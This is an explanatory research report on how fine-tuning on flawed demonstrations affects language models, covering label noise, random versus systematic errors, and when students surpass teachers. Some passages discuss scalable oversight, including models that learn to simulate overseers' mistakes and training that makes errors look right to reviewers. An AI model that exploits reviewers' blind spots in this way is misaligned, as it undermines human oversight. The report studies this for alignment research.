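# What a model learns from demonstrations whose conclusions are wrong

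## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers often teach a model to solve problems by collecting solutions written by people or other models and adjusting the model until it produces similar ones. Some of these solutions contain a mistake and end in a wrong answer. Much of the work before the wrong answer may still be sound, so it is hard to guess what the model will learn from such a solution.

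*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution by Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to a school math problem. Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags. One bag tears and loses half its sugar. How much sugar is left? The solution divides 24 by 4 to get 6 kilos per bag, halves 6 to find the loss of 3 kilos, and subtracts to find that the torn bag still holds 3. It then adds the three whole bags to the torn one as 3 × 3 + 3 = 12, using 3 kilos for each whole bag instead of 6. The correct total is 21. The method suits the problem, the first three steps are right, and the arithmetic in the last step is correct, so the answer is wrong only because of that one number.

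Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of solutions like this one, which use a sensible method but reach a wrong answer. The developer then asks the model how much flour a baker has left if 40 kilos are stored in five equal sacks and a quarter of one sack spills. A model that learned only the method would answer 38. A model that also learned the mistake would count the four whole sacks at 6 kilos each, like the damaged one, and answer 30. Chandra and colleagues found that training on solutions with wrong answers can improve a model, even though the second outcome may seem more natural. The question is when such training teaches a skill that carries over to new problems, and when it teaches the mistake.

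A *demonstration* is an example of how to do a task, which a developer gives a model to imitate. The *overseer* is the person or model that supplies or approves the demonstrations. Chelsea's demonstration consists of a *reasoning trace*, the written steps that many papers call a chain of thought, and a *conclusion*, the final answer of 12 kilos. A trace is a *correct trace* if its conclusion passes the answer check and a *wrong trace* if it fails.

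These last two labels describe only the conclusion. Chandra and colleagues sorted their traces with software that compared final answers, and the reasoning in one of their correct traces is nonsense. The problem asks how many ways a student can pick four courses from a list of six if the choice must include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The trace counts the same three valid programmes three times and reaches a total of 9, which happens to be the right answer.

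### From predicting text to imitating solutions

Before a model trains on demonstrations, it goes through pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict ordinary text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this phase as predicting what follows the beginning of a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text.

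Predicting text well takes skill. Marks and colleagues give the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it accurately, a model must have learned something about how long multiplication works. A pretrained model has therefore learned a good deal of arithmetic before any overseer shows it how to solve the problem about Chelsea's sugar.

But it may not use that arithmetic to answer anyone. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a textbook chapter by Nathan Lambert, gives the example of a pretrained model that is asked for the capital of France and might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common in its training text. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer changes this by training the model further on pairs of prompts and responses, with the same objective as before. Developers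 usually mask the prompt, leaving its tokens out of the calculation, so that the model learns to produce responses and not users' questions. They also adjust the model less at each step, typically with a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than in pretraining.

The objective is short enough to write out. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ consisting of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

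$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to a token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the demonstration. Training lowers this quantity across the whole set of demonstrations. With natural logarithms, a token that the model expected with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Surprising tokens therefore weigh more than predictable ones.

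In Chelsea's trace, the surprising token is probably the 3 written where a 6 should be. A model with decent arithmetic would put most of its probability on 6 there, so the loss is high, and training pushes the model towards writing 3 in similar places. A competent model learns little from the final 12. The loss on each token is calculated given the earlier tokens, including any mistakes, and 3 × 3 + 3 is 12, so the model already expects that answer.

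The conclusion is also a very small part of the text. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, point out that standard SFT weights every token of the response equally, although the final answer, which decides whether the solution counts as correct, is much shorter than the reasoning. In a school problem, the answer is a few tokens among perhaps a hundred or several hundred. Examples in recent training sets can be much longer. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) gives average lengths of 9,109 and 26,969 tokens per example for s1K and s1K-1.1, two widely used sets of reasoning traces. A five-token answer is less than a thousandth of an example that long. Its share of the training signal may be larger, because surprising tokens contribute more, but the model is still trained mostly on the reasoning.

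The loss formula contains the prompt, the demonstration and the model's probabilities, but no term for whether the demonstration is correct. If the demonstration concludes with 12 when the correct answer is 21, the loss still falls as the model's probability for that text rises. The model can favor true answers only if the overseer's demonstrations are mostly right or pretraining has already made the true continuation more likely.

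### What a student could pick up

In this report, the *student* is the model in training and the *teacher* is the source it imitates. A student that gets better at predicting Chelsea's trace might be improving at any of several things.

The model might learn the method, which is to find the amount per bag, work out the damage to one bag, and add the rest. The developer hopes it will learn this method, which gives 38 kilos of flour. If the model can already do the sums, the demonstrations may only bring out that ability. This is usually called *elicitation*, as opposed to teaching the model something new.

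The student might instead learn to answer as the overseer does, mistakes included. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its developers train it to answer questions about the vault using answers from people who watch the camera footage. Training could produce a "direct translator", which reports what the system has itself worked out about the vault, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer it predicts a person would reach from the footage. The two agree whenever the person is right. If the training data include a person's mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. If the people never err in training, both have the same loss, and the data don't determine which one the developers will get.

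With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, SFT loss is lowest when the student gives the same answers as the teacher, with the same frequencies. Real fine-tuning stops well short of that limit and starts from a model that already has abilities of its own. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes two possibilities. A strong student could imitate a weaker supervisor, errors included, because it is trained to match the supervisor's answers. But a strong pretrained model should already represent the task well, in which case the supervisor only has to elicit what the model already knows. Much of the disagreement about wrong demonstrations is about which of these effects is stronger in a given case.

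Format and length are easier to learn than either. For some problems, Chandra and colleagues had the teacher end each solution with fixed wording that gives the final answer and adds "I hope it is correct." A student trained on these solutions will learn to write this after right and wrong answers alike. It will also learn to number its steps, take about as many as the teacher does, and stop when it has an answer. These habits can raise its test score without improving its arithmetic if it used to ramble past the point where the answer belonged.

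Finally, the student might infer what kind of author writes this way. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a language model predicting a text can infer properties of its likely author and use them in what it writes next. Marks and colleagues apply this idea to fine-tuning, arguing that training on a response makes the model's assistant more like a character who would give that response to that prompt.

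Chelsea's trace suggests an author who knows how to solve the problem and got careless at the end. Another trace from Chandra and colleagues, who had instructed the teacher to invent formulas, suggests a different kind of author. The problem is to find how many lemons 4 gallons of lemonade take if 32 gallons take 24. The correct answer is 3, but the trace divides 24 by 32, multiplies the result by the square root of 24 and then by 4, divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26. An answer check rejects both traces without distinguishing between them. But a student that treats them as evidence about an author could reasonably infer that a joker or a saboteur wrote the lemonade trace, and such an author might give bad answers on many other subjects.

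A single round of training can strengthen the method, the imitation of the teacher and the picture of a careless author at once, because all three lead to much the same text on the training problems. They lead to different text on problems the student has not seen.

### Random and systematic error

What a model learns from wrong demonstrations depends largely on what kind of mistake the overseer makes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the human overseer as a function $H: X \to \Delta Y$, which takes a question from the set $X$ and returns a probability distribution over the possible answers $Y$. Each answer the overseer gives is one draw from that distribution.

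A *random error* is a mistake that can't be predicted from the question, so it differs from one draw to the next. Chelsea's 12 looks like a random error, because the same Gemma model, given the same problem, also wrote a trace that reaches 21. A *systematic error* recurs on recognisable questions, and someone who knows the pattern can predict it. For example, if a teacher sincerely believed in the square roots and cube roots of the lemonade trace and applied them to every ratio problem, anyone who knew the rule could compute the teacher's wrong answers in advance.

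A reader can seldom tell from one demonstration which kind of error it contains. If Gemma miscounted the undamaged containers in every problem where one container breaks, the sugar mistake would be systematic too, but Chelsea's trace would look the same. The distinction concerns the source and shows up only over many demonstrations. The remedy also differs, according to the post, because a procedure that consults the overseer can overcome random error by asking often enough, but with systematic error it has to find different questions on which the overseer is reliable.

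Human overseers make both kinds. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the pessimistic case that human raters' errors are regular enough to describe briefly, so the best predictor of their answers also predicts their errors. Experiments can provide evidence on whether fine-tuning a pretrained model produces anything close to that best predictor, which his claim doesn't address.

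### Why oversight depends on the answer

Answer checks work for school problems because somebody already has the answers. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. To train the model on that kind of work, they would still have to approve some outputs and reject others, and some of their approvals would be wrong.

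In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't specify how. A task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Their main examples of hard-to-supervise tasks come from AI safety research, such as judging what a set of test results implies about how a model will behave after release.

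Bowkis and colleagues also take an example from physics. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. An overseer grading explanations of light at the time would have approved demonstrations that relied on the aether, and a second overseer would probably have done the same. Physics recovered because later experiments and theory exposed the mistake. They argue that safety research on very capable systems may not be able to recover in this way, because the mistake could come to light only after developers have released a dangerous model.

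Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on such judgements makes the remaining errors harder to find, because it optimises the model's work to look right to reviewers and leaves the errors they tend to miss. They suggest that developers can either try to improve the supervision, for example by breaking a hard task into parts that people can judge, or train on easier tasks and rely on the skill to carry over to the hard ones. The second option requires developers to predict what the student will do where nobody can score it. A developer can delete Chelsea's trace from a training set because the correct answer, 21, is on record. The tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues have no recorded answers, so the wrong demonstrations that an overseer approves will stay in the training set.

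## Random errors and why they cancel

Wrong demonstrations do the least harm when their errors are random. A teacher's right answers to a question all agree, while random wrong answers scatter, so a student that pools enough of them can become more accurate than the teacher. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists this first among five ways an imitator could outdo the people it imitates. When people's estimates of a number vary, the average estimate has a smaller error than the individual estimates do on average. Where answers can't be averaged, as in a choice between chess moves, taking the most common answer can also reduce error.

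### From the teacher's frequencies to the most common answer

Take a single question $x$ that the teacher has answered many times, and leave the reasoning steps aside for now. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$, and $q(y \mid x)$ for the student's probability. The average SFT loss on this question is the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

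$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x) \;=\; H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how much the teacher's answers vary, and training the student can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between teacher and student. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the student gives each answer exactly as often as the teacher does. If several teachers supplied the answers, $p$ is the average of their distributions.

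Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if a student reproduces the average of several experts' answer frequencies and draws its answers from that average, its expected score is the mean of theirs, so it can't exceed the best expert's. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question.

The improvement comes from how the developer turns the student's probabilities into an answer. Language models have a setting called temperature, $T$, which replaces each probability $q(y)$ with

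$$\frac{q(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{z} q(z)^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures favour answers that were already likely, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable option.

Suppose a teacher solves Chelsea's sugar problem many times. It gives the correct answer, 21 kilos, in 40% of its attempts, 12 in 35%, and 24, which leaves out the spill, in the other 25%. A student that copies these frequencies is right 40% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the formula squares each probability, giving 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, so the student is right 0.16/0.345 of the time, or about 46%. At temperature 0.1 it is right about 79% of the time. With greedy decoding it always answers 21, even though the teacher was wrong in most of its attempts.

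The right answer only has to be the most common one, by any margin. But if the teacher had given the wrong answer, 12, in 40% of its attempts and the right answer, 21, in 35%, greedy decoding would return 12 every time, and the student would do worse than the teacher.

The argument applies less strictly to full reasoning traces. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each position, but the resulting trace may not end in the teacher's most common conclusion, since many differently worded traces can lead to the same number. A developer can avoid this problem by sampling many traces and counting their conclusions. Low temperatures can also make a reasoning model repeat steps in a loop during long traces, as *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes.

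### How much random error is too much

For symmetric noise, in which every wrong answer is equally likely, a short calculation shows how bad a teacher can be. Suppose that there are $K$ possible answers and the teacher errs with probability $\alpha$. The right answer then has probability $1 - \alpha$ and each wrong answer has probability $\alpha/(K-1)$. The right answer is the most common as long as

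$$1 - \alpha > \frac{\alpha}{K-1}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \alpha < \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

If the teacher's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the right answer is still the most common one as long as the teacher is wrong less than half the time with two possible answers, less than 75% of the time with four, or less than 90% with ten. At these limits, all answers are equally common and the teacher's answers contain no information. If a maths problem could plausibly have any of a thousand answers, the teacher could be wrong 99% of the time and the right answer would still stand out.

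Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, turned this observation into a theorem about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into $K$ classes. Some inputs are ambiguous, such as a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7, so even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. The theorem applies to any learning method that is consistent, meaning its estimates of the label probabilities converge on the true ones as the training set grows. If such a method trains on labels with symmetric noise below $(K-1)/K$, its error rate on clean data converges to the Bayes error. The method doesn't need to correct for the noise or take the noise rate as an input.

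The proof takes a few lines. If $r_k$ is the probability that class $k$ is correct for a given input, then the noisy label names class $k$ with probability

$$\frac{\alpha}{K-1} + \left(1 - \frac{\alpha K}{K-1}\right) r_k.$$

Below the threshold, the factor in front of $r_k$ is positive, so the noise brings the probabilities closer together but doesn't change their order. The most probable class under the noisy labels is therefore also the most probable under the correct ones. With enough data, a consistent method learns the noisy probabilities, and picking the class with the largest one gives the same choice as the best possible classifier.

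This result applies as the amount of data goes to infinity, and it assumes that the errors are spread across different wrong answers. If all the errors on a question fall on the same wrong answer, that answer becomes more common than the right one once the error rate passes one half, however many other answers are possible. Priebe and colleagues also trained image classifiers on noisy labels, and the classifiers' accuracy fell only slowly until the noise came close to the predicted limit.

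### What random error costs in data

Below the threshold, random errors mean that the student needs a larger training set. Suppose a teacher gets yes-or-no questions wrong 40% of the time. A majority vote over five of its answers to the same question is right about 68% of the time, and a vote over 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. Training sets seldom contain 101 answers to one question, so the student has to pool evidence from different questions that follow the same rule, such as all the problems in which one of several containers breaks.

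Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out what this pooling requires. Their learner has a list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees least often with the teacher. Let $e$ be the teacher's error rate, and let $d$ be the fraction of questions on which a candidate rule is wrong. With only two possible answers, the rule and the teacher disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of

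$$d(1-e) + (1-d)e \;=\; e + (1-2e)\,d.$$

The correct rule has $d = 0$ and disagrees with the teacher at rate $e$. A bad rule's disagreement rate is higher by $(1-2e)d$, compared with $d$ if the teacher made no errors. When the teacher errs 40% of the time, a rule that is wrong on 10% of questions disagrees with it 42% of the time, and the correct rule disagrees 40% of the time. With a perfect teacher, these rates would be 10% and 0%.

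Telling a rate of 42% from one of 40% takes many examples. The chance variation in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a difference half as large takes four times as many examples to detect. Since random error shrinks the difference by a factor of $1-2e$, the amount of data needed grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$. A learner needs roughly three times as much data if the teacher errs 20% of the time, 25 times as much at 40%, 100 times at 45% and 2,500 times at 49%. These multipliers come from a general bound, and a given learner may need more or less data on a given task.

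*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) reached the same factor without assuming a finite list of rules. When both classes have error rate $e$, a classifier's expected error on the noisy labels equals $1-2e$ times its true error, plus a constant that is the same for every classifier. The best classifier on the noisy labels is therefore also the best on the true ones. The paper also gave an error bound for learners that adjust their loss to allow for the noise. The part of the bound that comes from having limited data grows as $1/(1-2e)$. Such terms usually shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting that growth takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many examples.

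Errors chosen to mislead the learner can do far more damage than random ones, even when there are far fewer of them. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li that, against such errors, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below the share of bad examples. With 10% malicious examples, a learner can't be guaranteed to be right more than 90% of the time, whereas with 40% random errors it can get as close to perfect as its supply of data allows.

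### A hundred random labels for each clean one

Even when the data contain enough information, a learner may not be able to extract it. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples can be computationally infeasible, even when the rules are very simple. Neural networks learn by changing their parameters a little after each batch of examples, not by searching a list of rules, and only experiments could show whether random errors cancel in that process too.

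Rolnick, Veit and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They diluted correctly labeled images with images whose labels they picked at random. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct. That is an error rate of 89%, just under the theoretical limit of 90% for ten classes, which is the error rate of pure guessing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one.

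Training moves the parameters in the direction of the gradient, averaged over all the examples in a batch. Rolnick and colleagues argue that the gradients from random labels point in different directions and mostly cancel, while those from correct labels, which are slightly more common than any particular wrong label, point in the same direction. If this is right, noise should do less harm when batches are larger, and in their experiments it did. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect, accuracy stopped falling as the noise increased.

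The amount of data needed rose about as steeply as the theory predicts. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each was accompanied by ten random labels, and about 10,000 when each was accompanied by fifty. The full training set, including the random labels, therefore grew 23-fold, from 22,000 examples to 510,000. The clean share of the data fell from 1/11 to 1/51, for which the inverse-square rule predicts an increase of about 21-fold. The thresholds are approximate, so the close match may be partly luck.

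These were image classifiers trained from scratch nearly a decade ago, and the experimenters chose every wrong label without looking at the image. Even when they made some wrong digits more likely than others, the choice depended only on the true digit. A badly written 7 was no more likely to get a wrong label than a neat one, whereas a tired human labeller would mislabel badly written digits more often.

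### When the student memorises the errors

A student with a limited training set can also lower its loss by memorising the wrong answers one at a time. *ChronoSelect* (2025), a paper on training with noisy labels, traces the modern discussion of this danger to two findings from 2017. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can memorise an entire dataset even when its labels are random. Arpit and colleagues then found that networks usually fit simple patterns that many examples share before they fit the exceptions.

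*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) shows the two phases in a small network. After five passes through a training set with 20% wrong labels, the network gave the true answer for 96% of the mislabelled examples. With 80% wrong labels, it still did so for 83%. Memorisation began after ten to twelve passes, and after 200 passes the network reproduced 96 to 98% of the wrong labels. Its accuracy on new examples had peaked between the third and sixth pass and then declined. A developer who stops training early can therefore get a model that has learned the pattern but few of the errors.

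Language models can go through the same phases. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a random wrong total. One training example gave the total of 3012 + 2473 as 7143. By step 4,000 the model predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, though it had never seen their correct totals. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong totals.

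In the end the model reproduced almost all the errors and still did nearly perfectly on new sums. Du and colleagues examined it with the logit lens, which shows what a model would answer if its computation stopped at an intermediate layer. At the third of four layers, they could read off the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised wrong digit for about a tenth. By the last layer, the wrong digit had replaced the correct one for almost all of these sums. The model was still doing the addition, then overriding the result on the sums it had memorised. Du and colleagues had similar results with 2% and 10% errors, but they expect generalisation to collapse if the error rate is high enough.

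Early stopping isn't always the remedy, though. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, here one with 113 hours. The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the right ones. Liu and Lu suggest that each wrong label can produce a larger gradient than each right one under the full-batch training they used, in which every update draws on the whole training set. They saw the same order on MNIST.

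The networks had nevertheless learned to add. In a trained network of this kind, each neuron's parameters form a wave-like pattern. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, accuracy on new sums became almost perfect, even after training with 80% wrong labels. Without this filter, the outputs had been much worse because the memorised errors obscured the rule. The result is encouraging evidence of what networks can learn from bad data, but the filter depends on knowing the mathematical form of the solution, and nobody knows that form for how a large model solves word problems.

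Fine-tuning experiments on pretrained language models show how much random errors can reduce performance when data are limited. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports on three models trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, with some of the training labels flipped. Because there are only two possible labels, a student with unlimited data should perform as well at any flip rate below 50% as it would with correct labels.

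| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91% | 91% | 89% | 76% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | 94% | 91% | 82% | 58% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 94% | 92% | 95% | 85% |

All three models performed well with 20% of the labels flipped but had lost accuracy by 40%. Llama-2's improvement at 30% suggests that chance affects the individual figures considerably. The translation results fit the idea that scattered errors do little harm. Replacing 40% of the French reference translations with unrelated sentences lowered Llama-2's score only from 52 to 50, and no particular wrong sentence would have appeared often enough to compete with the right one. However, the wrong answers in a reading-comprehension task were also random, and Qwen2's score there fell from 68 to 50, so the harm depends on more than the number of possible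 wrong answers.

Errors do more damage when they concentrate on one wrong label. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a text classifier fine-tuned on 2,818 examples. Changing 20% of the labels to random alternatives lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while changing the same share to a single, easily confused alternative lowered it by 7.4 points. The right label was still the most common by a wide margin in both cases, but the concentrated errors narrowed that margin, which does more harm when the training set is small.

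Models also differ in how readily they memorise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the attempts that match a reference answer. Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the reference answers wrong. Llama's results got worse at 50%, and it fitted wrong answers nearly as fast as correct ones. These errors were a harsher test than random ones, because each wrong reference answer was the model's own most frequent mistake.

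So far the errors have been in the answers. Random errors in the questions can teach a model the wrong rule even if every answer is right. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to compute functions of strings of zeros and ones after flipping some of the input bits at random. The models learned a few special functions correctly, such as whether most of the relevant bits are ones. On randomly chosen functions, they usually settled on a simpler function that predicted the noisy training data about as well as possible but failed on clean inputs. Flipping input bits mixes together cases that the true function treats differently, and more data of the same kind doesn't separate them.

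Small errors matter less in ordinary text than in arithmetic. In the fine-tuning experiments with flipped reviews, typing errors in the inputs barely changed the scores, presumably because a review with a few misspelt words still makes sense. A wrong digit in an arithmetic problem changes the problem, and in a reasoning trace every written number is an input to the steps that follow.

### Students that outplay all their teachers

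Chess provides the clearest demonstration that a model can outperform everyone it learned from when their errors cancel. Zhang and colleagues trained three models to predict the next move in games from the chess site Lichess. The first model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The models read the games as plain text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then played several hundred games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to reduced strength.

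Zhang and colleagues measured ratings of around 1500 for the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 when they sampled at a temperature of 0.001, which is nearly greedy decoding. Both models played better than any player in their training data, but only at low temperatures. This happens because a weak player makes many reasonable moves and then blunders, and different players blunder differently, so the sensible move is often the most common one in a given position. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where a good move made a large difference.

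The model trained on players up to 1500 gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random slips. Stronger players may share gaps in their understanding, in which case their errors would be similar and wouldn't cancel. In positions that came up often, the moves in the 1500 dataset varied less than those in the other two. This only partly supports the explanation, because nearly every middlegame position is unique, so the comparison mostly covers openings and endgames.

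Errors can also cancel between teachers who know different things. For example, on questions with ten options each, one expert might always get chemistry right and guess at law, while another does the reverse. On a chemistry question, the average of the two puts 55% on the right answer and 5% on each wrong one. Greedy decoding from this average is right on every question in both subjects, although each expert alone is right on only 55% of an even mix of the two subjects.

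Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this kind of pooling in language. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of them. For every other fact, an expert held a false belief of a plausible type, such as the wrong country. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the experts' paragraphs. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

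Each of these experts has a consistent false belief, so a developer who asked one of them a thousand times would get the same wrong answer every time. The errors are random only across the group, which is why the number of experts matters. Many sets of reasoning traces come from a single teacher model, and more samples from that model can't cancel an error it makes consistently.

Abreu and colleagues say that a student can surpass its teachers by averaging out their mistakes only if those mistakes are uncorrelated. They add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote is unreliable. A student can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because experts then outnumber the misinformed on each topic. Cunningham makes the same point about specialisation, but notes that this advantage disappears where the most talkative people are the least accurate, as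 with conspiracy theories.

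## Systematic errors and why they are learned

Pooling a teacher's answers cancels out its errors only if the errors vary from answer to answer. If the teacher makes the same mistake on every question of a certain kind, pooling makes the student more confident in that mistake.

Papers on noisy labels call this input-dependent or instance-dependent noise, because the chance of a wrong answer depends on the question. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) defines a function $\rho_y(x)$, the probability that the teacher mislabels the input $x$ when its true label is $y$. Under symmetric noise, this probability is the same for every input. When the noise depends on the input, the probability is higher for inputs the teacher finds hard, such as blurred photographs. A systematic error is the extreme case, in which the probability is close to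 one on some recognisable group of inputs.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose an overseer labels photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and labels every mushroom with a ringed stem edible. The photographs and labels would be the same whether the ringed mushrooms were all edible or all poisonous. A training method that uses only these data would therefore produce the same model in both cases, and in one of them the model would be wrong about ringed mushrooms. More photographs labeled by the same overseer would not help, because their labels would also be the same in both cases.

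In symbols, the data show how often the teacher gives each label $\tilde{y}$ to each kind of input:

$$P(\tilde{y} \mid x) = \sum_y P(\tilde{y} \mid y, x)\, P(y \mid x).$$

The last factor is the truth, and the one before it is the teacher's pattern of errors. We can learn only the left-hand side from the data, and many different pairs of these factors produce the same left-hand side, so the truth is not statistically identifiable.

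The mushroom overseer is an extreme case, but the problem doesn't depend on that. Im and Grigas assume that a teacher's two error rates on any input, for positive and for negative labels, add up to at most some number $\rho$ below one. They then build two worlds that differ on a single kind of input. With $\rho = 0.5$, their construction works out as follows. In one world, two thirds of these inputs are positive, and the teacher labels a quarter of the positives negative. In the other world, one third are positive, and the teacher labels a quarter of the negatives positive. Either way, exactly half of the labels come out positive:

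$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The best answer is "positive" in the first world and "negative" in the second, and the student can only guess. From this, Im and Grigas prove that for every learning method there is some world in which its expected error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least $\rho/16$, about three percentage points in this case, however many examples it is trained on.

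Im and Grigas also prove an upper limit: with enough data, a student that simply fits the noisy labels has an error rate at most $3\rho$ above the best it could achieve. Both limits are proportional to $\rho$, and they conclude that without further assumptions, sophisticated corrections for noise are unnecessary. That seems too strong as practical advice, because the two limits differ by a factor of 48, and the upper one is trivially true once $\rho$ exceeds a third, since no error rate can be above 100%.

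### Which assumptions are enough

Something from outside the data has to separate the two worlds. How much a developer needs to assume depends on the noise.

A reviewer might wrongly reject 10% of good essays, whatever their subject, so that the error rate depends only on the true label. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) points out that even then, the truth is unidentifiable unless the developer knows the error rates or assumes something about the structure of the data. A 40% approval rate could mean that 40% of the essays are good and the reviewer is always right, or that half are good and the reviewer wrongly rejects a fifth of them. Im and Grigas describe the usual solution, which is to assume that the data include anchor points, inputs whose true label is certain. If the developer knows that certain essays are good, the rejection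 rate on those essays gives the reviewer's error rate on all good essays. This fails for input-dependent noise because the error rate on some essays no longer gives the rate on others. Both worlds in Im and Grigas's proof contain anchor points.

Noise can depend on the input and still do no lasting harm. Im and Grigas cite a result by Menon and colleagues for teachers whose chance of error on a given input is the same whether the true label is positive or negative. Such a teacher might err on 10% of sharp photographs and 40% of blurred ones. As long as the error rate stays below half for every input, the noise doesn't change which label is more common for any of them, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels.

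For noise that does change it, the methods that Im and Grigas survey all use extra information. One assumes that errors depend on recognisable parts of an object, another has experts clean some of the labels, and a third requires a confidence score with each label.

Extra labels can also help. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) shows that the truth becomes identifiable with at least $2C-1$ noisy labels per item, where $C$ is the number of classes. That is three labels for a yes-or-no question and 19 for a choice of ten. But the result assumes that the labels on an item are separate draws that depend only on its true class. If three overseers all trust ringed stems, their labels share the same error and count as only one opinion. The paper's method borrows the additional labels from similar items, and a systematic error is likely to affect those too.

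*Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) notes that such assumptions may fail in practice and are hard to verify from noisy data alone.

A pretrained language model has a great deal of outside information, including enough arithmetic to work out that 12 is the wrong answer to Chelsea's sugar problem, so it can distinguish the two worlds. But the SFT loss doesn't depend on correctness. If the teacher consistently answers 12, the loss favours 12 even in a student that could have worked out 21.

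### What an exception costs to learn

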